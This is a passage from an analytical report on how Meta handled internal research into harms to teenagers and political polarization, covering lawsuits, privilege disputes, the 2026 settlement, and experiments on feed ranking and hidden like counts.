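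The bad press was also well known when Meta began the project. If people had felt no better after quitting, Meta would have had unusually good evidence in its favor, because people expected to feel better. It is hard to believe that the company would have dismissed that result for the same flaw.

It is unclear how much Meta gave up by stopping the study, since Insurance Journal's account gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement. If the brief's account is right, Meta overrode the research itself. Growth explains this only indirectly, because the study didn't propose a change to the product, and fear of how the result would look fits better.

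The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That answer may have been literally true, since a one-week study of people leaving Facebook doesn't quantify harm to teenage girls. It would still have been misleading if Meta had ended its own attempt to measure such effects.

### Zuckerberg's email of September 15, 2021

The day after The Wall Street Journal published its story about the Instagram surveys, Zuckerberg wrote to senior executives that recent events had made him "consider whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues." The email became public in early 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a Verge article, quotes it at length.

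Zuckerberg thought Meta attracted criticism because it studied problems that its competitors ignored. He wrote that Apple didn't seem to study "any of this stuff" and had no staff reviewing content, an approach that had "worked surprisingly well for them." He thought YouTube was deliberately ignoring its problems, while Twitter and Snap might lack the resources to study theirs. He also complained that reporting more child sexual abuse material made it look as though Meta's platforms had more of it.

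The comparison with Apple is weak because, as 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* points out, Apple doesn't run a social network, and iMessage is an encrypted messaging service. But Zuckerberg had a point about incentives. A company that counts abuse carefully will report more of it than one that doesn't look, and a journalist comparing the two may blame the wrong company.

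His executives discussed several answers. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, called continuing the research "the responsible thing to do". He suggested limiting it to problems that clearly correlated with use of Meta's products. That would focus the research where Meta was most likely to be at fault, but the company would have to study a problem before it knew whether there was a correlation. David Ginsberg, another vice president, largely agreed and thought the research was necessary for a good product, whatever social purpose the research served.

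A few days later Guy Rosen, who led integrity work, set out options ranging from centralizing the teams working on highly sensitive topics, so that Meta could control who saw their material, to disbanding those teams and hiring outsiders when it needed research. The executives chose to centralize and planned to announce this after Instagram's chief, Adam Mosseri, had testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the news would leak and make it look as if he had been hiding something, and Meta announced it before he testified.

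News reports describe the email in stronger terms than the passages they quote. 9to5Mac reads it as suggesting that Meta do less research. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) describes Zuckerberg as asking whether the company should stop studying mental health harms. He did raise the possibility of pulling back from the research, but his executives kept it and restricted access to it. That October, he publicly told financial analysts that critics were using leaked documents selectively "to paint a false picture of our company" (Fortune, 2021).

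### Lawyers and research after 2021

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025 about how centralization affected researchers. Both had studied how people used Meta's virtual reality headsets. They were among six current and former employees who gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Meta couldn't cross-examine them at the hearing, but senators later asked both to respond in writing to the company's denials.

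Jason Sattizahn wrote in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that Meta's lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. They told him that some studies were too "risky" because Meta would then know what they found. They also limited how he could analyze data and who could read his reports. After Haugen's disclosures, he wrote, they edited the results of nearly every report he published at Meta. When researchers objected, lawyers told them that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves.

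Savage describes the same practices in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. She was the only researcher in virtual reality who specialized in young users. When Meta planned to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, she needed to interview children aged 10 to 12. Her assigned lawyer took months to find a way to do this, and the legal department never gave permission. Lawyers had also stopped her from studying what harm children were experiencing, so she collected examples from public app reviews.

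Savage also proposed Project Horton, a study of how to establish users' ages. Meta approved it but never carried it out. Meta says research leaders dropped the project because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage answers that the parental tools had come out before the project was approved, so they were no new reason to cancel it. Birth dates entered by children were also among the unreliable evidence she had wanted to examine.

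Meta denies the central charge. It told The Washington Post that lawyers only give advice and never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to pursue. Spokeswoman Dani Lever said the researchers' examples were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative." Meta also said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that the whistleblowers themselves had done many of those studies. A count of approvals can't show whether lawyers changed the questions or the findings. It would refute a claim that Meta had banned such research, but neither researcher made that claim.

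The researchers also accuse Meta of deleting evidence of sexual harm to a child under 13 from an interview in Germany. By their account, a mother was taking part when her elder son began to describe his younger brother's use of a headset. Meta neither confirmed nor directly disputed those events. Lever said that privacy laws require a company to delete information from children under 13 if it lacks a parent's consent.

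Sattizahn and Savage argue that the laws cover only information that a child gives directly or that identifies the child. This seems too narrow a reading of European law, which protects information about anyone who can be identified. The boy may well be identifiable, since Meta had recruited his mother for an interview. But Lever's summary makes an exception for parental consent, which both researchers say the mother gave.

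In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research to reduce the company's liability. The advice was in four documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, after the wave of lawsuits had begun. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports that the judge ordered Meta to hand them over under the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection from legal advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud.

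Williams needed only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and her ruling left open whether Meta had followed the advice. The company called the exchanges routine and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. In January 2026 a California federal judge decided that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). Courts therefore disagree about whether such advice looks like fraud. Either way, Williams's description of the lawyers' advice supports Sattizahn and Savage.

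More direct evidence came out at a trial in August 2026. Lawyers for the states revealed that Instagram's in-house counsel had removed data from a presentation on teen safety before Mosseri saw it, to limit his "litigation exposure risk". Law360's *'News To Me'* reports that Mosseri testified, "this is all news to me". The removal is hard to reconcile with Meta's account of lawyers who merely offer suggestions, although cutting data from slides isn't the same as altering a study. A record of launch decisions wouldn't reveal this problem, because an executive can't accept or reject a finding they were never shown.

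Concern about legal exposure explains most of this record better than concern about growth does. Growth still seems to explain part of it, since Sattizahn says a research director told him explicitly that better age data would probably force Meta to remove many accounts, which would lower engagement.

### Privileged documents and the October 2026 release

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential messages in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary business discussion doesn't make it privileged. Zuckerberg's email about research had "privileged and confidential" in its subject line but still entered the public record.

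By March 2026, Meta had released more than 73,841 documents that it had earlier listed as privileged, months after the deadline for exchanging evidence, according to *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026). In August, Gonzalez Rogers called one of Meta's lawyers "absolutely wrong" about the legal standard (Law360, *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns*). In September, she ordered Meta to recheck another 300 documents. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation used for withheld documents (Law360, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

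A larger review began in October, supervised by a retired magistrate judge. On November 13 the plaintiffs asked for sanctions, saying Meta had reversed its position on about 93% of the documents reviewed so far (Lozano, 2026, *Meta Accused of Hiding Evidence in Teen Addiction Lawsuits, Faces Sanctions*). They want the judge to tell jurors about the withheld records and to make Meta pay their legal fees for the dispute. The 93% figure comes from the plaintiffs, and the documents reviewed first may not be typical of the rest. Meta says its lawyers acted in good faith and calls the motion a litigation tactic. Gonzalez Rogers will hear arguments on December 14, and Meta has until December 30 to finish the review.

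Some of the formerly withheld documents became public in late October 2026. They show that Meta turned down internal requests to study how social media affected teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes frustrated researchers asking, "if the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes would legal approve?" O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, has co-written research comparing technology companies to the tobacco industry, so she isn't neutral, but the question needs little interpretation. The researchers evidently thought that lawyers were choosing studies based on their possible findings.

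O'Connor also describes plans to work with the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the US government, on a study of social media and young people's mental health. Meta hoped to "get credit" for suggesting the study and to "greatly shape" its questions. Staff considered another group as a fallback and wanted to make sure that evaluations of product features were left out. Companies often suggest questions to outside scientists, which can be harmless, but leaving out product features would be a larger problem because it would exclude the design choices that integrity teams exist to examine.

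Most of the headlines were about Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to worsening mental health among teenagers. Meta's staff had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him. This is evidence of a plan, but not that any particular scholar took part. One executive hoped that someone called "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, would write a critical piece, but Gelman says nobody at Meta contacted him about Haidt. *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) quotes a similar denial from Candice Odgers, another critic of Haidt.

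In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, the researcher danah boyd (2026) complained that people now doubt the sincerity of scholars who had known nothing of Meta's plan to influence the debate. The plan has therefore made it harder for independent researchers to defend a view that Meta happens to share.

### The trials and the settlement

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in a test case over social media addiction. Courts use test cases to see how juries respond before dealing with thousands of similar claims. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The second test case never reached a jury. YouTube settled in June, and the plaintiff dropped the suit in July after settling with every defendant except Meta, according to a timeline by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

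New Mexico's case concerned what Meta had told the public. Torrez alleged that Meta had presented its products as safe for teenagers while it knew of design choices that addicted children and helped predators reach them. He argued that disclosing the company's own research findings would have corrected those statements. The jury found against Meta on March 24, 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict.

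Twenty-nine states made a similar claim in a federal lawsuit in 2023. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, on August 18, 2026, and accused Meta of covering up research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). The California lawyer Megan O'Neill said in her opening statement that Meta had set out to "hide the truth from the public" (Fortune, 2026). Two days earlier, Gonzalez Rogers had refused a request from Meta that would have barred a whistleblower from testifying, calling it a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness" (Law360, *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*).

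Arturo Béjar, who had led child safety work at Meta, was one of the main witnesses. He testified that the company was obsessed with increasing its number of users. He also said that internal studies found young people having harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta admitted in public (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*).

Part of such a gap can come from what a company chooses to count. Facebook has said that hate speech makes up about 0.05% of views, or one view in 2,000. If those views were spread evenly, a person who saw 1,000 posts a week would have a 39% chance of seeing hate speech at least once that week (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). A parent would draw very different conclusions from these two numbers, even though both would be accurate.

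The states also questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", the prompt that Instagram was testing when Haugen's documents came out. They accused him of publicly promoting it even though very few teenagers used it.

On August 26, Meta settled. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that the deal covers 52 attorneys general, including those of territories and the District of Columbia, while PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) counts 47 states. The judge approved it the same day, though she again raised concerns about Meta's use of privilege (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Its main terms are:

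- Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion. About $12 billion is guaranteed, and roughly $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments.
- Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They can also switch to a feed without personalized ranking, and Meta will hide like counts from them by default.
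- An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data, internal documents and communications, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general.
- An injunction forbids Meta to make misleading statements about its safety features.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Its *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* cites more than a decade of safeguards. The settlement ended the trial while the states were still calling witnesses, so Meta never presented its full defense and no jury in that case decided whether it had hidden its research. Suits by individuals and school districts continue. The next federal trial, of a school district's claims against Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and Snap, is due in February 2027.

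### Punishing companies for what they knew

In his email, Zuckerberg anticipated the main objection to these lawsuits. If a company's own studies become the best evidence against it, its lawyers will advise it to study less. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that a feature harms teenagers. If a study confirms the harm, the company will have to spend $40 million on a redesign or face much larger damages for ignoring the result. Doing the study therefore has an expected cost of $20 million, not counting the price of the study itself. Now suppose the company skips the study and would pay only $10 million if the harm became public, because it could plead ignorance. Its expected cost is then $5 million, which is $15 million less than if it had done the study.

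These figures are invented, but some events at Meta fit the logic. The company tightened access to research soon after Haugen's leak, and the advice Williams quoted came after the lawsuits began. Savage says Meta's legal department told her the new process was meant to "mitigate risk" to the company. According to an internal document, Meta had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations."

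The timing suggests, however, that punishment isn't the whole explanation. Meta stopped Project Mercury in 2020, before Haugen copied her files and the current wave of lawsuits began. And if Zuckerberg was right about his competitors, they had studied very little even though no one had punished them for their findings. Shielding companies from liability would make research less risky for them, but wouldn't give them much reason to do it or to act on what they found.

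Many of the claims also concern what Meta told the public. A company that finds a problem and discloses it faces little risk from a deception claim, although it may still be sued over the harm. But a company can also avoid a deception claim by saying nothing, so a rule against misleading statements only partly removes the incentive not to look for problems.

A legal duty to investigate could make investigating the cheaper choice. In the example, any penalty above $15 million for failing to investigate would be enough. So would damages above $40 million for harm the company should have found, even if it didn't know about it. Drug makers already have to run trials before they sell a medicine and report side effects afterwards. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year.

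The value of such duties depends on the quality of the research companies do to satisfy them. A company could meet a badly written requirement with a survey limited to positive outcomes. Meta's researchers wondered whether the lawyers would allow that kind of study. A company could also approve a project and never run it, as happened with Horton. A useful rule would have to specify who chooses the questions and who sees the data before lawyers edit it.

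The August settlement does some of this by letting the auditor read internal documents and requiring Meta to write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta carries out the settlement, and its other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

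The section on age comes closest to imposing a duty to investigate. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults on Facebook and Instagram with a required level of accuracy. Savage had wanted to investigate much the same problem for virtual reality headsets.

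## Experiments on the changes researchers proposed

A manager who rejected a fix that would have failed was right to reject it, though perhaps for a bad reason. To judge whether a manager should have overruled researchers, one needs to know how much harm the change would have prevented and how much use or revenue the company would have lost. Stepanov's memo on reshares mentions such a trade-off but not its size. Results on both harm and use or revenue are public for Instagram's test of hiding like counts.

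### Project Daisy

In April 2019 Instagram announced that it would test hiding each post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. Adam Mosseri, Instagram's chief, said he wanted to "depressurize" the app, mainly for young people. According to internal documents, the project, code-named Daisy, would also signal that the company "cares about wellbeing". *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reproduces the test results from Haugen's files.

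From November 14 to December 25, 2019, Instagram hid the counts for 12% of its monthly users worldwide. The table shows how their behavior differed from that of other users. A change smaller than its margin of error could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | All users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | −0.09% (± 0.07) | +0.02% (± 0.16) |
| Time on the app | −0.29% (± 0.24) | −0.19% (± 0.49) |
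| Likes | −1.16% (± 0.32) | −1.04% (± 0.40) |
| Comments | −2.13% (± 0.70) | −2.67% (± 1.03) |
| Ad clicks (last two weeks) | −0.92% (± 0.30) | Not given |
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | Not given |

The losses were small, but the sample was so large that most of them were clearly real. A 1% loss is $100 million on every $10 billion of yearly revenue, and the margin of error runs from $10 million to $190 million. Teenagers liked and commented less, but the time they spent on the app did not clearly change.

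Instagram also surveyed several thousand people, apparently on a five-point scale. By week 7, younger users with hidden counts less often compared their likes with other people's (2.44, against 2.64 in the control group) and cared less about their own (2.80 against 2.92). They were also more likely to think that hiding the counts made Instagram better. But the two groups felt about equally good while looking at their feed (3.51 and 3.52). Older users with hidden counts felt slightly worse in week 3, though that gap had mostly closed by week 7. A later internal study estimated that Daisy reduced negative social comparison (feeling worse after comparing oneself with others) by 2%.

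The Shorenstein paper's summary says Daisy had "positive effects" on teenagers' well-being, which is generous given these scores. Hiding the counts made likes matter less, as Daisy's designers had hoped, but it did not make young people feel noticeably better within seven weeks.

Facebook tested its own version only in Australia. The test showed no clear change in revenue, but the margin of error was 2.3 percentage points, so it could have missed a loss twice as large as Instagram's. Older users had never worried much about likes, and teenagers were only about 5% of Facebook's users. The researchers recommended dropping the idea on Facebook.

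### From default to optional setting

In November 2019, Mosseri said he would stand by hiding like counts even if people used Instagram less. Fortune (2019) quotes him as promising to "make decisions that hurt the business" if they were good for people's health.

The researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020. They called it "a judgment call" and relied partly on the warm reception from policymakers, journalists and academics. Instagram did not launch it. A follow-up document compared launching an adjusted version with blocking Daisy because it had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue.

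According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts's (2023) complaint against Meta, researchers recommended Daisy in October 2020, and an employee called it a "rare case" of a product change that could improve well-being for almost everyone. Others at the company ranked it "extremely low" among the problems to solve. Meta stopped funding the team late that year. The complaint quotes internal reasons for the refusal, including "non-trivial revenue impacts". The plaintiff selected that quotation, but it is consistent with both the test results and the document about commercial targets.

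In May 2021 Instagram launched Daisy as an optional setting, with like counts visible by default. In its announcement, Instagram (2021) said that hiding the counts had been "beneficial for some, and annoying to others". Mosseri told reporters that the change had less effect than expected on how people felt and how much they used the app, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. BNN Bloomberg's *Instagram will let users hide likes* reports that some people used Instagram more because they felt less pressure, while others used it less because they couldn't see what was trending.

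Massachusetts calls this public explanation false. But Mosseri's claim about feelings is close to what the survey found, and a 0.3% fall in time spent is indeed small. He was misleading mainly because, in Platformer's account, he doesn't mention revenue, which the company had treated as a reason to block the launch.

An internal document from August 2021 supported employees' earlier warning that an optional setting would achieve almost nothing. Only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when Instagram hid them by default and let people restore them. This implies that about 65% restored the counts, which supports Mosseri's claim that many users disliked the change.

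Instagram could have hidden the counts by default and let anyone restore them. Meta will do that for teenagers under its August 2026 settlement with the states, almost six years after the researchers' October 2020 recommendation. Management weakened the proposal, which had a real but narrow benefit, partly because of revenue.

Massachusetts's complaint describes another experiment, in which Meta's researchers changed Instagram's recommendations and saw "a meaningful drop in exposure" to harmful posts among young users. Meta allegedly rejected the change because of its "clear engagement cost". The complaint doesn't give the size of the drop or of the loss of engagement, so readers can't judge whether Meta's decision was reasonable.

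Meta sometimes decided on a proposal without an experiment. In 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president for product design, proposed banning photo filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Her colleagues consulted 21 outside experts, who generally agreed that the filters were a concern for mental health. Zuckerberg refused the ban in April 2020, citing demand for the filters and saying he had seen "no data" that they were harmful. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than an experiment, so his doubt may have been sincere. But a temporary ban was already in force, so Meta could have restored the filters for a random group of adults and compared that group with everyone else. The complaint doesn't mention anyone asking for such a test.

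### The 2020 election studies

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics work with its researchers to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 colleagues. The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Several examined affective polarization, or hostility toward people who support the other party.

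For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer insults and slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly.

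A chronological feed looks like a poor fix. Fortune (2023) reported that users who were given one spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, so Meta would have lost business to rivals without measurably reducing users' hostility.

Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, and their polarization did not change significantly. This has some bearing on Zuckerberg's refusal to remove the downstream boost for all posts, because it supports the worry that reshares carry useful news as well as rumors. However, Facebook's staff had proposed something milder than removing every reshare. They wanted to reduce misinformation and incitement, which can do damage without changing how the average user feels about the other party.

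The third experiment tested showing users less from sources that share their politics. A researcher on the project notes in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* that people often suggest this change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that the team reduced such posts by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes and beliefs, including belief in false claims, changed detectably.

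Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, welcomed the results in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions*, writing that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. The word "alone" makes the claim easy to defend, since hardly anyone thinks Facebook is the only cause. David Lazer, who worked on all four papers, interpreted the results differently. According to Fortune, he concluded that people look for content matching their views, and that algorithms help by "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do." On his reading, the algorithm has an effect, even if removing it for three months doesn't change anyone's mind.

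### Emergency measures and "independence by permission"

Facebook was changing its feed while the academics studied it. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and several colleagues objected that the chronological-feed experiment had overlapped with the 63 break-glass measures. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Facebook had temporarily altered. Bagchi's group estimated that the changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to Courthouse News.

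Emergency measures can reverse the result of an experiment that compares feeds. Suppose the usual algorithm shows people 100 false posts a month and a chronological feed shows them 90. Emergency measures then cut the algorithm's figure by 24%, to 76. An experiment run then would show that the chronological feed increases false posts by 18%, although it would normally reduce them by 10%. The figure of 90 is invented, but Guess and colleagues did report more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, and that finding is the most open to this objection.

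The experiment remains a fair test of the two feeds as they were in late 2020, because Meta assigned users to them at random. The measure that demoted low-quality news also ran for only about a third of the study. The objection matters more when Meta uses the results to defend its ordinary algorithm. It also lends some support to the integrity staff who designed the measures. However, Bagchi's 24% is an outside estimate, and a trial that withheld the measures from a random group would have given stronger evidence.

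According to Clegg, Meta did not pay the academics on the project and could not restrict their findings. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project as an independent evaluator, still called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned that it should not become the model for such research. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) cites his verdict in assessing a newer paper from the same project. The academics had the final say over that paper's text, but 12 of its 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and every measurement came from Meta's own systems.

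An academic in that position can write freely about the data but must trust the company's account of how it produced them. Academics also can't repeat the experiment unless Meta agrees, so they can't choose a moment that would embarrass the company or test a change that Meta doesn't want tested. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and according to the newer paper, the intervention tested there "is no longer possible".

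### Paying people to leave

Outside researchers can run experiments without a platform's permission by paying a random group of users to deactivate their accounts and comparing them with people who keep using the platform as usual. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* followed two earlier experiments of this kind. It found that people who stayed on Facebook knew more about politics and felt worse than people who left. The well-being result was in the same direction as that of Project Mercury, the study Meta stopped in 2020, and participants' expectations may have influenced both.

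The loss of knowledge is harder to explain by participants' expectations, because people can't answer questions about the news correctly just by expecting to. The reshare experiment also found a loss of knowledge. Both results suggest that a safety measure that only removes material from people's feeds can leave them less informed.

Deactivation studies are better evidence about Facebook as a whole than about any particular proposal. A person who leaves gives up divisive posts along with friends' photos, groups, advertisements and a habit that filled part of the day. If they feel better, nobody can tell which of these changes was responsible. Ranking experiments are closer to the changes that integrity teams proposed to their managers.

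### Changing the feed from outside

Since 2024, researchers have been able to run ranking experiments without the platform's help. Participants install a browser extension that intercepts their feed, sends the posts to the researchers' server, and displays them in a new order.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested changes to people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as harmful and made up about a tenth of people's feeds. After three days of normal use, the researchers spent a week moving these posts lower in some participants' feeds. In a separate trial, they added more of them to other participants'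 feeds. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The first group also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though this effect had faded by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants didn't notice the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

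Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their study was far too small to settle that question for a company. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That is 16% lower, but with about 700 people in this part of the study, the difference could be chance. Instagram could detect a 1% change in likes because it tested Daisy on 12% of its users. Piccardi and colleagues could have missed a 10% loss, so a manager who worries about losses of 1% would learn little from their result.

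*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. For six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative raised posts that showed compassion or reasoning and lowered insulting ones. Another added news from 95 credible sources of varied political leanings.

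On average, the five new rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues had planned to examine ten outcomes, so one could appear statistically significant by chance. But the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, and earlier experiments had found effects of similar size. Well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence did not change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

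The results for time spent are the most relevant to overrides. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best even for its own business, so some safer designs may not hurt the business. They are right about X. On Facebook, a manager may see the loss as serious even if an academic would call it trivial. For someone who uses Facebook for half an hour a day, 22 seconds is 1.2%, about four times the fall in time spent that Instagram recorded for Daisy.

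### Switching the algorithm on

The election studies took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also gave it to people who had not been using it. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed in 2023, and the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks.

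The political views of X users who switched the algorithm off changed little, which matches the result on Facebook and Instagram. People who switched it on used X more and moved toward conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Before Musk bought the company, Twitter's own researchers had found that its ranking gave right-wing parties extra reach.

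Gauthier and colleagues traced the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and some followed those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so it still reflects the algorithm's earlier recommendations. An experiment that removes the algorithm for a few weeks therefore can't measure the effects it had in the preceding years.

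This considerably weakens Clegg's interpretation of the election studies but does not refute it. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who avoid a default setting may differ from everyone else. X in 2023 was also a different platform from Facebook in 2020. Affective polarization, the outcome in Clegg's claim, did not change in either direction. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions about current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

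### Harm that builds up or spreads

An experiment on individuals also misses whatever the algorithm does to everyone at once. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* makes this point about the election studies. If ranking rewards anger, politicians and publishers will write angrier posts, and those posts will reach people in the control group too. Facebook's researchers had heard exactly this complaint from European parties in 2019. In simple terms:

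total effect = effect of a person's own feed + effect of what others post because of everyone's feeds

Suppose 10% of posts on a platform would be hostile if no ranking algorithm favored them. Publishers adapt to the algorithm by posting more hostile content, which raises the share to 20%. The algorithm then ranks those posts higher, so they make up 25% of what users see. If an experimenter moves a few thousand users to a chronological feed, hostile posts will fall to 20% of what those users see, and the experimenter will report an effect of 5 percentage points. The algorithm's total effect is 15 points, but the experiment leaves out the 10 points that come from publishers adapting.

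These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The missing part could be small, or even beneficial if a ranking encourages people to post more for their friends. So a null result from an individual experiment is still some evidence that a feature is harmless, especially for effects that should appear quickly in a person's own mood or behavior. It is much weaker evidence about what parties choose to publish or how a teenager's self-image develops over several years.

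Experiments also have trouble detecting rare harms. If a feature doubled the yearly risk of some serious outcome from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a year-long experiment with 10,000 people in each group would produce, on average, one case in the group without the feature and two in the group with it. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

A platform could run a better experiment by changing the ranking for a whole country or region and comparing it with similar places. Publishers there would then have a reason to adapt. It could also keep a group of users on the old feed for years, as Twitter did. Both designs are slow and expensive, and outsiders using a browser extension can't run the first.

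A manager who asks for experimental proof will therefore get precise figures for a safety measure's losses but only vague ones for the harm it prevents. Instagram needed two weeks to measure Daisy's effect on ad clicks to within a third of a percentage point. It would have had to hide public like counts from whole groups of friends for years to find out whether teenagers are happier growing up without them.

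## Staffing cuts since 2022 and their measured effects

When a company cuts its safety staff, outsiders can compare the platform before and after to see what difference those people made. This is much weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because no company chose at random which teams to cut, and several rewrote their rules at about the same time.

### From 40,000 workers to "skeleton teams"

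Facebook's safety workforce grew quickly after 2016. Rosen counted 35,000 people working on safety and security for the 2020 US election, and later more than 40,000. He gave no breakdown by job. The total probably includes many contractors, since the company has paid firms such as Accenture to review posts (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Civic Integrity's roughly 300 people would have been less than 1% of the total, so closing a team of that size would hardly change it.

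In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, including engineers and ethics specialists. Margaret Gould Stewart, the executive who proposed banning cosmetic-surgery filters, had founded it in 2018 to look for possible harms in products the company was developing. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, links the decision to cost-cutting. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and Zuckerberg had said in July that teams would shrink. The company said it remained committed to the team's goals and would find other jobs for most of the team's members.

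In November 2022, Twitter began laying off about half of its staff, including nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team. In early 2023, YouTube reduced its small group of misinformation policy experts. One source told The New York Times that this left one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide (*Combating Disinformation Wanes at Social Media Giants*).

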